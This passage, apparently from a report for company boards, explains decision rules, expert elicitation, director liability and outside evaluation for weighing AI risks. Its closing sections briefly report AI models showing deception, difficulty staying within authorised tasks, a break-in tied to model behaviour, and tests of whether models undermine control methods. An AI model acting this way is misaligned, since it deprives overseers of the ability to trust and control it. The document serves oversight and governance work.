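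### Regret and the value of finding out

If the $5 million decision is still close, the board can ask how costly each mistake would be. Regret is the difference between the expected cost of the chosen option and that of the best option, given the true probability. In millions of dollars:

| If the true probability is | Expected cost without safeguard | Expected cost with safeguard | Regret without | Regret with |
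|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.4 | 5.1 | 0 | 4.7 |
| 0.5% | 2.0 | 5.4 | 0 | 3.4 |
| 1% | 4.0 | 5.8 | 0 | 1.8 |
| 3% | 12.0 | 7.4 | 4.6 | 0 |
| 10% | 40.0 | 13.0 | 27.0 | 0 |

The largest possible regret is $27 million without the safeguard and $4.7 million with it. A board using the minimax regret rule chooses the option whose largest possible regret is smallest, so it would buy the safeguard.

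This rule uses only the lowest and highest estimates. With two options, it amounts to acting on their midpoint, here about 5%, so the board would pay up to $16 million a year. If a sixth adviser said 40%, the midpoint would rise to 20% whatever the other advisers thought. The board should therefore decide whose estimates are credible before it calculates regrets.

The same table shows how much it would be worth to learn more before deciding. If the five advisers are equally likely to be right, buying the safeguard is better by $4.3 million on average. A board that first learned which adviser was right would avoid a wasted purchase in three of the five cases, saving $2 million on average (the sum of the last column divided by five). No study should cost more than this, and a real study would be worth less because it could not identify the right adviser with certainty. For the $2 million safeguard,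 the same information is worth about $0.4 million, because fewer of the estimates favour not buying and an unnecessary purchase wastes less money.

Waiting three months for a study before buying the $5 million safeguard would save $1.25 million in fees but forgo about $2.3 million of expected protection. If the contract allows cancellation, the company should buy the safeguard now and run the study in the meantime.

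### Worst cases and precaution

Maximin is the rule of choosing the option with the least bad worst case. If the worst case is that the most worried adviser is right, the expected cost is $40 million without the safeguard and $13 million with it, so under this rule the board should buy the safeguard. The board would pay up to $32 million a year for it, however many other advisers gave low estimates.

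If "worst case" means the worst thing that can happen, maximin leads to the opposite choice. The company could lose $400 million without the safeguard and $405 million with it, because the safeguard makes the error less likely but does not rule it out. A board applying maximin this way would reject every imperfect safeguard of this type. Anyone who recommends planning for the worst case should therefore say which worst case they mean.

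The strong form of the precautionary principle forbids any action that might cause a disaster until someone has shown that it is safe. Critics object that this can forbid every option, including the precaution, because a disaster might follow from that too. If a hospital refuses an AI system because it could give dangerous advice, patients could die because a diagnosis came too late without it. A company that delays an AI security tool for fear of errors is exposed to attackers for longer.

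Defenders of the precautionary principle usually revise it to cover only severe and irreversible harms, and they require evidence of a plausible route to the harm. They also count the dangers of the precaution itself and keep the precaution in proportion to the threat. These revisions bring the principle close to a break-even calculation. The main remaining difference is who has to make the case when the evidence is poor. Narayanan and Kapoor put that burden on people who want to restrict AI, while the precautionary principle puts it on people who want to take the risk.

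### Steps that cannot be undone

A mistake does less harm if the board can reverse it, so irreversible steps need stronger evidence of safety. Suppose an AI agent would save a company $4 million a year for five years, but would save nothing and cause a $100 million loss if it had a hidden flaw. If the board must choose between full use and no use, full use is worthwhile when the chance of a flaw is below about 17%.

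Suppose the company can first try the agent on a tenth of its accounts for a year. The trial would reveal any flaw, but it would bring only a tenth of the savings and, if the agent is flawed, a tenth of the loss. Starting with full use is better only if the chance of a flaw is below 4%. If the company could switch off a flawed agent early enough to limit the loss from full use to $10 million, that threshold would rise about sevenfold, to 29%.

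The trial is less useful if the flaw appears only when everyone uses the agent, or only after several years. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) distinguishes learning by doing, which requires expanding a technology, from learning by waiting, which happens as time passes. Expanding the technology risks spreading something dangerous that nobody can withdraw, while waiting delays the benefits.

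Koh and Sanguanmoo analyse a regulator who doesn't know what a company has learned about its technology or how much risk it wants to take. They prove that the best guarantee against the worst case is a cap on how far the company may expand in each period, which the regulator adjusts as evidence arrives. The company may know more than the regulator but is more willing to take risks. If it expands more slowly than the cap allows, that is because waiting might prevent an irreversible mistake, and its caution also benefits the public.

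A board can set an upper limit on the use of AI agents and leave managers free to stay below it. Similarly, a company can release a model in stages, first to a few testers, then to selected customers, and then to the public, stopping if problems appear. Publishing the model's weights, the numbers needed to run it, should come last, if at all, because nobody can recall the copies.

A preset trigger is an agreement to act if a particular warning sign appears. It can help directors who disagree today, because they may agree about what the sign would mean. Suppose a sign is ten times as likely to appear in a year when the agent will cause the $400 million loss as in any other year. Seeing it multiplies the odds by ten, which changes the five advisers' estimates to 1%, 4.8%, 9.2%, 24% and 53%. The number of estimates above the 1.56% break-even probability of the $5 million safeguard rises from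 two to four. The board can agree in advance to buy the safeguard if the sign appears, provided the safeguard would still have time to prevent the loss.

Developing AI more slowly does not reduce every risk. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) separates the danger of having a powerful model in use, which accumulates every month, from the danger of training a stronger one, which does not depend on how long training takes. A slower schedule therefore increases the first danger and leaves the second unchanged, unless people use the extra time to make the systems safer.

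### Harms that fall on everyone

The break-even calculation assumes that the organisation survives to benefit from its precaution. After an existential catastrophe, the organisation and its insurer might both be gone, and holding more cash would not help the organisation survive. Most organisations can also do very little to make such a catastrophe less likely. Their precautions would remove almost none of the risk, so no realistic estimate of its probability would justify a large precaution for their own benefit.

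A company can prepare for smaller disasters, such as a week without electricity or the sudden loss of its AI supplier, and these preparations are useful whatever the cause. Boards therefore don't all need the same estimates.

The boards of frontier AI companies can change the probability of a catastrophe, so they need to know how much each decision would change it. Suppose the risk is 10% if a company continues as planned and 9% if it pauses for a year while its rivals carry on. The pause would prevent 80 million expected deaths, a tenth of the total. But if a less careful rival took the lead and raised the risk to 11%, the pause would do harm. Directors cannot tell from a single p(doom) which of these cases they face. They need forecasts of extinction and loss of control under each option, along with evidence from tests and near misses. Some of the forecasts should come from people who do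 not own shares in the company.

Some of these boards' choices do not depend on the total risk. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a company that wants to give more computing power to safety research and can take it from customers or from work on stronger models. In the main scenario, taking it from customers and using more of it early lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%. If the starting risk is 25%, it falls to 14%. The condition that determines which source is cheaper is the same at both starting risks, and depends on matters such as how much computing power customers could use once development is complete. According to one frontier company's 2026 accounts, at least 73% of its computing spending went to uses other than serving paying customers. At that level, Gan finds it cheaper to take the power from work on stronger models. The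 calculations rest on the AI Futures Project's judgements rather than on measurements, so the exact figures deserve little trust.

A frontier company's board might also adopt a limit on risk. The AI Futures Project gives the example of a 1% existential risk per company per month. If three companies ran at that limit for a year and their risks were independent, the total risk would be about 30%. Gan asks whether a company could keep a monthly limit and also promise to delay development by no more than a year. In the scenario, it could keep both commitments only if safety research is at least 57% as productive as assumed, and nobody has measured that productivity. The 57% requirement is the same whether the risk at full speed is 75% or 5%, but only because Gan lowers the limit in proportion to the risk. A company that cannot be sure its safety research will be productive enough should decide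 in advance which of the two commitments it would break.

A pension fund or foundation that owns shares in thousands of companies cannot diversify away a disaster that hits the whole economy. The most useful estimates for its board are the expert panel's forecast of a major AI-driven event by 2050 and forecasts of which industries would suffer. Insurers need the same figures. A large investor can also press AI companies to take precautions, as far as its directors' legal duties allow.

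A foundation needs to know how much its next grant would reduce the danger. The panel on human-caused epidemics made this kind of estimate for two safeguards. Timing matters too, because a foundation that believes Hubinger's estimate of over 10% within a decade should spend its endowment much faster than one that expects most of the danger after 2050.

**Ordinary users of AI.** A retailer or hospital that gives up AI has almost no effect on the chance of human extinction. Its board should concentrate on fraud, errors by AI agents, leaks of personal data and the loss of a supplier. It can start to estimate these risks from recorded losses and short-range forecasts. High estimates of catastrophe also make it more likely that governments will restrict models the organisation depends on. They may also be a reason to support shared safety standards, which can achieve more than one customer's refusal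 to buy.

### How much risk a planner would accept

Economists have asked how much risk of extinction would be worth accepting in exchange for faster growth. They imagine a planner who decides for all of humanity and wants people to be as well off as possible. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) supposes that advanced AI would raise economic growth to 10% a year but carry a 1% chance of killing everyone in each year of use. Jones invented the 1% to illustrate the calculation.

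The planner uses the value of life to compare the gain from growth with the risk of extinction. In the United States, a year of life is worth about six times what an average person consumes in a year, so a 1% yearly risk of extinction is as bad as a 6% fall in consumption. That is less than the 10% gain from growth, so the planner uses the AI. As people grow richer, life becomes more valuable relative to further consumption, and the planner stops when a year of life is worth ten years' consumption. With logarithmic utility, this takes 40 years. People end up 55 times richer if they survive, and the total risk of extinction is about one in three. If the yearly risk is 2%, it is as bad as a 12% fall in consumption, and the planner never starts using the AI.

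The result also depends on risk aversion, which in these models measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people grow richer. Logarithmic utility has a risk aversion of 1. If risk aversion is 2, Jones's planner stops after four and a half years, at a total risk of 4%.

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, do a similar calculation for AI that takes over all important decisions and raises growth to 30% a year. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, leaves out economic growth and asks only whether people now alive would live longer on average. The table gives the highest one-off risk of extinction worth accepting under different assumptions:

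| Model | Assumptions | Highest acceptable risk |
|---|---|---|
| Jones | 10% growth, risk aversion about 1 | 35% |
| Jones | 10% growth, risk aversion 2 | 4.9% |
| Jones | The same, and AI halves death rates | 29% |
| Growiec and Prettner | 30% growth, risk aversion 1 | 45% |
| Growiec and Prettner | 30% growth, risk aversion 1.5 | 0.28% |
| Growiec and Prettner | 30% growth, risk aversion 2 | 0.001% |
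| Bostrom | Remaining life expectancy rises from 40 to 60 years | 33% |
| Bostrom | It rises from 40 to 1,400 years | 97% |

The acceptable risk ranges from almost none to almost certain death across these models, although they do not differ on the probability of catastrophe. The planner accepts much more risk when the benefits include longer lives, because the value of longer lives does not fall as people get richer. The planner weighs years of life gained directly against years of life lost.

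The 0.001% depends heavily on how Growiec and Prettner set up their model. They measure consumption relative to a subsistence level, and their results imply that people now consume about 47,000 times that level. With a risk aversion of 2, a year of life is then worth about 47,000 years' consumption, compared with six years' in Jones's model. Hardly anyone behaves as if life were worth 47,000 years' consumption per year, so Jones's 4.9% is more believable at that level of risk aversion. In both models, though, the acceptable risk falls steeply as risk aversion rises.

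Bostrom's 97% comes from comparing life expectancies. A 3% chance of living another 1,400 years gives an average of 42 years, slightly more than the 40 that people can expect without superintelligence. He compares the choice to risky surgery for someone who will otherwise die. The calculation gives no weight to future generations, and it assumes that superintelligence would stop ageing and that the only alternative is never to build it. When Bostrom allows for delay, he finds that waiting is often better if the risk is high and safety research is making progress, though usually for less than ten years. The comparison with surgery also leaves out consent, since most people, unlike a patient, would have no say in the launch of a superintelligent system.

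These models do not entitle a company's directors to impose a risk on everyone. Growiec and Prettner warn that a few political leaders or heads of AI companies will probably make the decision, and that these people seem unusually willing to take such risks. Jones notes that many people consider a 10% chance of extinction worse than the certain death of 10% of the population, although each person's chance of dying is 10% either way. Anyone who shares that view should accept less risk than the table suggests.

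### Spending against small probabilities

A planner can also pay to reduce the danger. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, starts from the roughly $10 million that US government agencies are willing to spend to save one life. At that rate, removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than annual GDP per capita. To allow for uncertainty about the size of the risk and how much of it money can remove, Jones ran 10 million simulations. The best choice was to spend at least 1% of GDP a year in 65% of them and to spend nothing in 33%.

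In Jones's model, the planner spends nothing when the risk is low and precautions work badly. Under the model's main assumptions, spending is justified only if the risk exceeds roughly 0.3% over a decade. The 2022 tournament's median estimates of the risk of extinction from AI, spread evenly over the years to 2100, come to about 0.05% a decade for superforecasters and 0.4% for AI experts. The model would therefore justify some spending only at the experts' estimate. However, Jones assumes that spending a whole year's GDP would remove only half of the risk that money can remove. If the first few billion dollars achieve more than that rate implies, some spending would be justified even at the superforecasters' estimate.

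Critics of such calculations object that multiplying a tiny probability by a vast loss can justify almost anything. Suppose a stranger asks a foundation for $10 million and says the project has a one-in-a-billion chance of saving humanity. At $10 million per life, eight billion lives are worth $80 quadrillion, so the project would seem to be worth $80 million. A foundation that relied on this arithmetic would give its money to whoever described the largest disaster, because anyone can make such a claim and no evidence could show whether the true chance is one in a billion or one in a trillion.

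The usual reply is that published probabilities of AI catastrophe are not tiny. Even the superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 was 0.38%. Jones points out that Covid-19 had a mortality rate of about 0.3% and that Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP in response. He also counts only people already alive, so his calculation does not depend on vast numbers of future people. The reply is weaker for someone who accepts the figure of under 0.01% attributed to LeCun.

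Even if the catastrophe is fairly likely, the chance that one grant prevents it may be tiny. Suppose a large research programme would cut a 3% risk by a tenth, and a foundation pays for a thousandth of the programme. The foundation's grant would then lower the chance of catastrophe by about one in 330,000. Unlike the stranger's number, this small number comes from claims that people can examine separately: the size of the risk, the effect of the programme and the foundation's share of the cost. A foundation should ask every applicant to break down the estimate like this, and turn down anyone who can offer only the final number.

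## How a non-technical board can obtain and test expert estimates

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart shortly after launch in January 1986, killing all seven people on board. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the presidential commission's report on the accident, the physicist Richard Feynman wrote that NASA's working engineers put the chance of losing a vehicle near 1 in 100 per flight, while its managers put it near 1 in 100,000. He pointed out that at the managers' figure, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one.

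NASA flew 135 shuttle missions and lost two vehicles, Challenger and, in 2003, Columbia. If the risk was 1 in 100 per flight, there was a 39% chance of losing at least two. If it was 1 in 100,000, the chance was less than one in a million.

### Questions that needed no knowledge of rockets

A board in charge of the shuttle could have found the weakness in the managers' figure before the accident by asking how well the flight record supported it. Shuttles had flown 24 times without a loss. The chance of that record was 79% if the engineers' estimate was right and nearly 100% if the managers' was, so the record favoured the managers' figure by less than 1.3 to 1. It could not support a figure as low as 1 in 100,000.

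Directors could also have asked how often similar machines had failed. Feynman cites a safety officer who counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 earlier rocket flights, or about 1 in 24. Anyone who claimed 1 in 100,000 for the shuttle had to explain why it was some 4,000 times safer. Feynman accepted that experience and special care would help, but thought even 1 in 1,000 was probably unattainable.

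Before a failed seal destroyed the space shuttle Challenger, hot gas had eroded rubber seals in the shuttle's booster rockets on several flights. The designers had intended no erosion, but managers took the safe landings as evidence that some was acceptable. A director could have asked whether anyone had predicted the erosion and what would happen if it went further.

Feynman suspected that managers had either exaggerated the shuttle's safety to secure funding or sincerely believed their figure because they hardly talked to their engineers. In either case, a board could have found the disagreement by asking engineers for written estimates that no manager had edited.

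Disasters like Challenger are poor evidence that the gloomier expert is usually right, because no commission investigates an engineer who predicts a failure that never comes. In the laboratory trial described earlier, the virologists' forecasts were the gloomiest and the least accurate. The shuttle managers' figure deserved suspicion because they could not say where it came from, and a board should also ask an adviser who says 30% where that figure comes from.

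### What courts expect of directors

Delaware's courts set the standards that matter most for American boards, because most of the largest US companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, are incorporated there. In the 1996 Caremark case, a Delaware court described directors' duty to oversee the company. Under the later version of this rule, directors can be liable if they make no good-faith effort to set up a system that brings central risks to their attention, or if they set one up and knowingly ignore its reports.

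In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), a shareholder sued over a board's alleged failure to set up a system for monitoring food safety. Three people had died after eating ice cream from Blue Bell Creameries that was contaminated with listeria. According to the shareholder, managers had received warnings about food safety, but the board had no committee for it, no regular time to discuss it and no rule requiring managers to report on it. Delaware's Supreme Court allowed the case to proceed because food safety was "mission critical" for a company that made only ice cream.

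By the same reasoning, the directors of a frontier AI company would find it hard to defend having no regular report on the dangers of its models. The directors of a hospital that lets AI choose treatments are in a similar position, but those of a retailer whose chatbot answers questions about deliveries probably are not.

However, the duty is narrow because shareholders must show bad faith, which is much harder than showing carelessness. After hackers broke into the software company SolarWinds, shareholders alleged that its full board had not discussed cybersecurity for more than two years. A Delaware court dismissed the case in 2022 because it found no bad faith. It also doubted that the duty covers ordinary business risks when the company has broken no law. A board that aims only to avoid liability could therefore oversee AI very badly.

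Section 141(e) of Delaware's corporation law also protects directors who rely in good faith on an adviser, if they reasonably believe the adviser is competent in the matter and the company chose the adviser with reasonable care. In *Brehm v. Eisner* (2000), the Delaware Supreme Court said shareholders can overcome this protection by showing, for example, that the directors did not rely on the expert, that the subject lay outside the expert's competence, or that the board overlooked something so obvious that no advice could excuse it.

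A researcher who builds language models is competent to explain how they fail, but it is less clear that anyone is competent to state the probability of human extinction. Hinton has called such figures a wild guess. A board would be in a safer position if it relied on experts for the facts and reasons behind an estimate, and recorded how it reached its own judgement. The statute also refers to officers, employees, committees and other persons, so directors who took a probability from a chatbot might struggle to claim the statute's protection.

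Australian law is stricter with directors who rely on advice. Under section 189 of the Corporations Act 2001, a court presumes that reliance was reasonable only if the director acted in good faith and independently assessed the advice. In *ASIC v Healey* (2011), directors of the Centro property group had relied on managers and an outside auditor when they approved accounts that listed well over A$1 billion of short-term debt as long-term. The judge held that they should have read the accounts carefully enough to notice the error. An Australian director who receives an estimate of the probability of AI harm should therefore at least check that it answers the board's question, that it is consistent with the adviser's other figures, and that the adviser can explain it.

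### Guidance and expertise

Most of the guidance on AI from directors' associations concerns an organisation's own use of the technology. The Australian Institute of Company Directors and the Human Technology Institute set out eight elements of good practice in *A Director's Guide to AI Governance* (2024), including clear responsibilities, staff skills and regular monitoring. That year the US National Association of Corporate Directors, in *Technology Leadership in the Boardroom*, advised boards to define who may make which decisions about technology and to assess directors' own proficiency. This advice is sensible, but it gives a board little help when one expert puts a risk at 0.1% and another at 10%.

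A board can recruit directors who understand the technology. *It Pays to Have a Digitally Savvy Board* (Weill, Apel and colleagues, 2019) found that 24% of large US-listed companies had at least three directors with digital experience, and that these companies grew faster and earned more than the others. The comparison can't show that the directors caused the success, because thriving technology companies also find it easier to recruit such people.

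Expertise does not necessarily make a board more cautious either. Minton, Taillard and Williamson (2014) found in *Financial Expertise of the Board, Risk Taking, and Performance* that US banks whose independent directors had more financial expertise took more risk before the financial crisis of 2007–2008 and did worse during it. The experts may have understood the risks and accepted them because shareholders stood to gain. An AI specialist on the board can help other directors ask better questions, but they should treat the specialist's probability as one estimate among several.

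### A procedure for asking

A board can collect estimates with a simplified version of the structured methods described earlier, such as Delphi and IDEA. A company secretary can run the process, and with five advisers it takes perhaps half a day of each adviser's time.

1. **Write the question.** State the event, the size of the harm, the dates and any conditions. Give it to two people who were not involved, and rewrite it if they disagree about what would count.
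2. **Choose advisers who differ.** They should have different employers and, above all, different views, since the LEAP panel's forecasts hardly varied by profession. A company might ask its own security engineer, an AI safety researcher, an academic sceptic, an insurance underwriter and a forecaster with a scored record. Each should disclose shares, fees and research funding.
3. **Collect private answers in writing.** Each adviser gives a best estimate, a range and reasons before seeing anyone else's. Pay everyone the same whatever they answer.
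4. **Ask what would change their minds.** An adviser should name a possible observation and say how far it would move the estimate.
5. **Include questions with early answers.** These should resolve within a year, so that the board can score them.
6. **Discuss, then ask again.** Advisers read one another's reasons, argue, and give a second private estimate. The board's chair should speak last, if at all.
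7. **Record dissent.** Advisers who disagree with the summary write their own paragraph, and nobody else edits it.
8. **Fix triggers.** The board decides in advance which events will lead to which action, and who judges whether they have happened.
9. **Repeat.** Ask the same question, in the same words, every year and after any trigger.

The company with five advisers could use the following sheet. Its figures are invented.

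| Question | Form of answer |
|---|---|
| 1. Will an error by an AI agent that we use cost us $400 million or more between 1 January and 31 December 2027? Include fines and compensation. Assume that we follow the approved plan for using agents and buy no new safeguard. | A percentage, the same figure as "1 in X", and the lowest and highest values you find plausible |
| 2. What would your answer be if we bought the proposed safeguard? | The same |
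| 3. Which past events did you start from, and how common were they? | Up to 100 words |
| 4. Where did your figure come from? Name any survey, colleague or chatbot you consulted. | A list |
| 5. What could happen by December 2027 that would double your estimate? What would halve it? | One event for each |
| 6. How many times in 2027 will staff have to reverse an agent's payment of more than $10,000? | A range that you are 90% sure of |
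| 7. How much will Americans report losing to cyber-enabled crime in the FBI's figures for 2026? | A range that you are 90% sure of |
| 8. Will our main AI supplier withdraw or restrict a model that we use before the end of 2027? | A percentage |
| 9. Do you, your employer or your funders gain or lose from our decision? | Details |

Question 4 helps the board avoid counting one published survey five times, and the "1 in X" format in question 1 makes advisers recheck a small percentage.

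Two ranges are too few to test anybody, so a real sheet should contain about ten. A well-calibrated adviser's 90% ranges will miss four or more of ten true values only about once in 80 tries. An adviser who misses four is very likely to be overconfident, and the board should treat the narrow range in answer 1 with suspicion. The board can use a Brier score to test percentages, such as the answer to question 8. Even a good result is only weak evidence that an adviser's estimates about a $400 million loss are reliable.

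Triggers need especially careful wording because people can agree about a danger and still disagree about whether a warning sign has appeared. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted Anthropic's view that the models the company had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thought those models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. If managers both define a threshold and decide whether the company has reached it, they can avoid acting without breaking the rule. A board should give that decision to someone whose budget and bonus do not depend on the answer.

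A trigger should specify an event, an action and a deadline, as in "Suspend all agents' payment rights within 24 hours if any agent gets around an approval limit." Wording such as "Act if agents become unreliable" is too vague to be a trigger.

### Words for probabilities

Directors and advisers often prefer words to numbers, but words can hide large disagreements. In 1951 US intelligence analysts wrote that a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia was a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who oversaw the estimate, meant a chance of about 65%. He recalled in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964) that when he asked the colleagues who had agreed to the phrase what they had meant, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

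The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reviews climate science for governments, gives each probability term a fixed meaning. "Very likely" means at least 90% and "likely" at least 66%. "Unlikely" means at most 33%, "very unlikely" at most 10%, and "exceptionally unlikely" at most 1%.

Fixed meanings for probability terms help only if readers know and use them. Budescu, Por and colleagues (2014), in *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world*, gave people in 24 countries sentences from IPCC reports. Readers typically took the terms to mean probabilities closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. Their interpretations were closer to the official meanings when the numbers appeared next to the words. Board papers therefore need a number beside every probability term, not just a glossary at the back.

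The IPCC's scale has another drawback for a board concerned with rare disasters. Both 1 in 100 and 1 in 100,000 count as "exceptionally unlikely", so NASA's engineers and managers could have signed the same sentence. The scale also could not help the company with five advisers, because the $2 million safeguard is worth buying above 0.63% and "exceptionally unlikely" covers figures on both sides of that. A board needs more terms at the low end, and they should not overlap. One possible scale is:

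| Term | Probability over the stated period | As odds |
|---|---|---|
| Likely | 50% or more | 1 in 2 or more |
| Possible | 10% to under 50% | 1 in 10 to 1 in 2 |
| Unlikely | 1% to under 10% | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 |
| Rare | 0.1% to under 1% | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 |
| Very rare | 0.01% to under 0.1% | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 |
| Extremely rare | under 0.01% | less than 1 in 10,000 |

"Rare" may sound like a reason to move on to the next item. For a large enough loss it isn't, so the board should always see the break-even probability next to the estimate. A one-page report on the five advisers' answers could look like this, again with invented details:

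| Item | Report to the board |
|---|---|
| Event | An AI agent's error costs us $400 million or more in 2027, if we buy no new safeguard |
| Estimates | 0.1% (rare), 0.5% (rare), 1% (unlikely), 3% (unlikely), 10% (possible) |
| Combined | Median 1%, mean 2.9%, trimmed mean 1.5%, geometric mean of odds 1.1% |
| Decision | A $2 million safeguard that removes 80% of the risk is worth its cost above 0.63%. All four combined figures are higher. Managers recommend buying it. |
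| Main disagreement | Whether an agent could split one large payment into many small ones that need no approval |
| Dissent | The adviser at 0.1% thinks our bank would stop such payments. The adviser at 10% has seen it fail to do so at another company. |
| Advisers' record | True values inside their 90% ranges last year: 9, 8, 9, 5 and 8 out of 10, in the order of the estimates above |
| Change since last year | Median up from 0.5%, after we gave agents access to supplier accounts |
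| Trigger | If an agent gets around an approval limit, the head of internal audit suspends all agents' payment rights within 24 hours |
| Next review | December 2027, or within two weeks of a trigger |

The main disagreement may be the most useful entry, because the company can settle it cheaply by running a test with its bank. The advisers' record gives reason for caution about the person who said 3%, whose ranges missed half the true values. Without that estimate, all four combined figures would still be above 0.63%, so the recommendation does not depend on it.

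### Outside evaluators at Anthropic

A company can test its own payment limits, but to check an AI supplier's claims about an unreleased model, it has to rely on outside evaluators whom the supplier lets in. These evaluators used to see little more than the finished model, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that tests at that stage could not have caught the behaviour behind the Hugging Face break-in, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo Research is an evaluator and gains from wider access, but the timing of the break-in supports its point.

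For its review of an Anthropic risk report in October 2025, METR read internal documents, received written answers to its questions and interviewed key staff. Outside reviewers can also find fault with a company's reasoning. In a later review, METR (2026) concluded in May that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risk from AI that automates research. METR considered a survey of Anthropic's staff to be weak evidence, partly because calibrated answers are hard to get. It expected the company to revise the public version of the report in response.

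In October 2026 Anthropic gave METR's staff access similar to that of its own employees. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) requires evaluators to have expertise in frontier models and to hold no shares in the company they assess. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices with its equipment, and Anthropic compares them to the examiners whom regulators place inside banks. The comparison makes the arrangement look stronger than it is, because Anthropic invited METR voluntarily, while a bank can't send its examiners away.

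Anthropic can remove information that falls into agreed categories, and it decides what falls into them, but it cannot veto METR's findings. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, though METR could publish its main conclusions about risk. Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other AI developers move faster. METR was free to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted information.

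Readers of that report therefore have to trust METR's judgement about evidence they can't see. Byrne (2026), the chair of a UK parliamentary committee, objected to this in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*. On 4 December he asked the company to share the full text in confidence by 11 December, after it had declined an earlier request. He accepted that commercial secrets may justify not publishing the report, but argued that they don't justify withholding it from a committee that would keep it confidential. A large customer's board could make the same argument and offer to sign a confidentiality agreement.

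### OpenAI's embedded assessors

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised "employee-like access" in September. On 16 November the company announced agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Several researchers told NPR that the agreements fall far short of the promise (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such work, that assessors can ask to speak to more staff, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time.

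The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the programme because OpenAI started it voluntarily and the assessors are credible, but he agrees that it does not meet Altman's pledge. Transluce, one of the assessors, similarly writes in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its six weeks of access to a handful of models, at least one of them unreleased, is not comparable to an employee's access. In *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo Research says a team of six will spend four months checking whether models try to undermine the methods people use to align and control them.

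These are the published terms for four of the reviews:

| Review | What the evaluator sees | What the company can remove or block |
|---|---|---|
| METR on an Anthropic risk report, under terms agreed before October 2026 | Anthropic's internal version of the report only | Anthropic could veto publication and redact anything |
| METR inside Anthropic, from October 2026 | Internal tools, with access like that of Anthropic's own risk staff | No veto. Anthropic can redact within agreed categories |
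| Transluce at OpenAI | A handful of models, selected safety tests and records of past runs | OpenAI approves the staff, can request redactions, and bars publication of results on internal-only models |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Training, tests and internal use, within agreed limits | Apollo Research can publicly explain the limits of its work |

Anthropic did not use the veto it held under the older terms. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) state in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic made no redactions and that they changed none of their conclusions. But a company can influence a report without using a veto, because evaluators who want to be invited back may soften their criticism. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI for its pilot, which removes one source of pressure, but Transluce hopes to return for a larger assessment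 in 2027.

OpenAI's ban on publishing results about internal-only models leaves a serious gap in the public findings, since those models worry employees most. However, Transluce will give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Directors on that committee should make sure they get the report directly from Transluce, rather than through managers who could summarise it.

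### Auditors under the White House accord

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed an accord with President Trump in September 2026 that covers internal controls, audits and board oversight. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as voluntary. In December the companies agreed to dates, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, lists:

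- **By 31 December 2026:** form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a timetable for technical safety controls
- **By 31 January 2027:** have minimum internal standards for those controls in place, and aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

The controls are meant to stop models from entering computer systems in unexpected ways, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. None of the five commitments covers what an auditor may publish or what happens if a company fails. By February 2027, a customer's board will be able to ask a supplier who its auditor is and whether the board committee met, and a vague answer to either question would be informative.

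An auditor also needs definite claims to check. Financial auditors compare accounts with agreed rules, but Cotra (2026) objects in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that AI companies seldom make standardised claims about risk that anyone could confirm or refute. There is no settled way to measure whether a powerful model would try to escape human control, and models may do well on the tests only because they were trained to. Her objection is strongest against certifying a model as "safe". Auditors can still check narrower points, such as whether a company monitors every internal use of a model and how quickly staff respond to an alarm.

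### The release that OpenAI shelved

A company's willingness to give up revenue is better evidence of its standards than a published promise. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release the following month. The company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests, according to Reuters (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*). The Wall Street Journal reported more deception and difficulty staying within authorised tasks. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

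The decision shows that OpenAI's internal tests can stop a release, but not that they are strict enough, because OpenAI wrote the standard, ran the tests and judged the result. Outsiders also cannot tell how often models have narrowly passed. The delay before the next model was short, so the decision is little evidence of what the company would do if safety required it to wait a year.

A board that buys AI services can put the following questions to any supplier, and compare the answers from one year to the next:

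- Which outsiders tested this model, at what stage of development, and who chose them?
- What did you ask them to remove, and did they say that it affected their conclusions?
- Who on your board read the complete version?
- Which test result would have stopped the release, and who could have overruled it?
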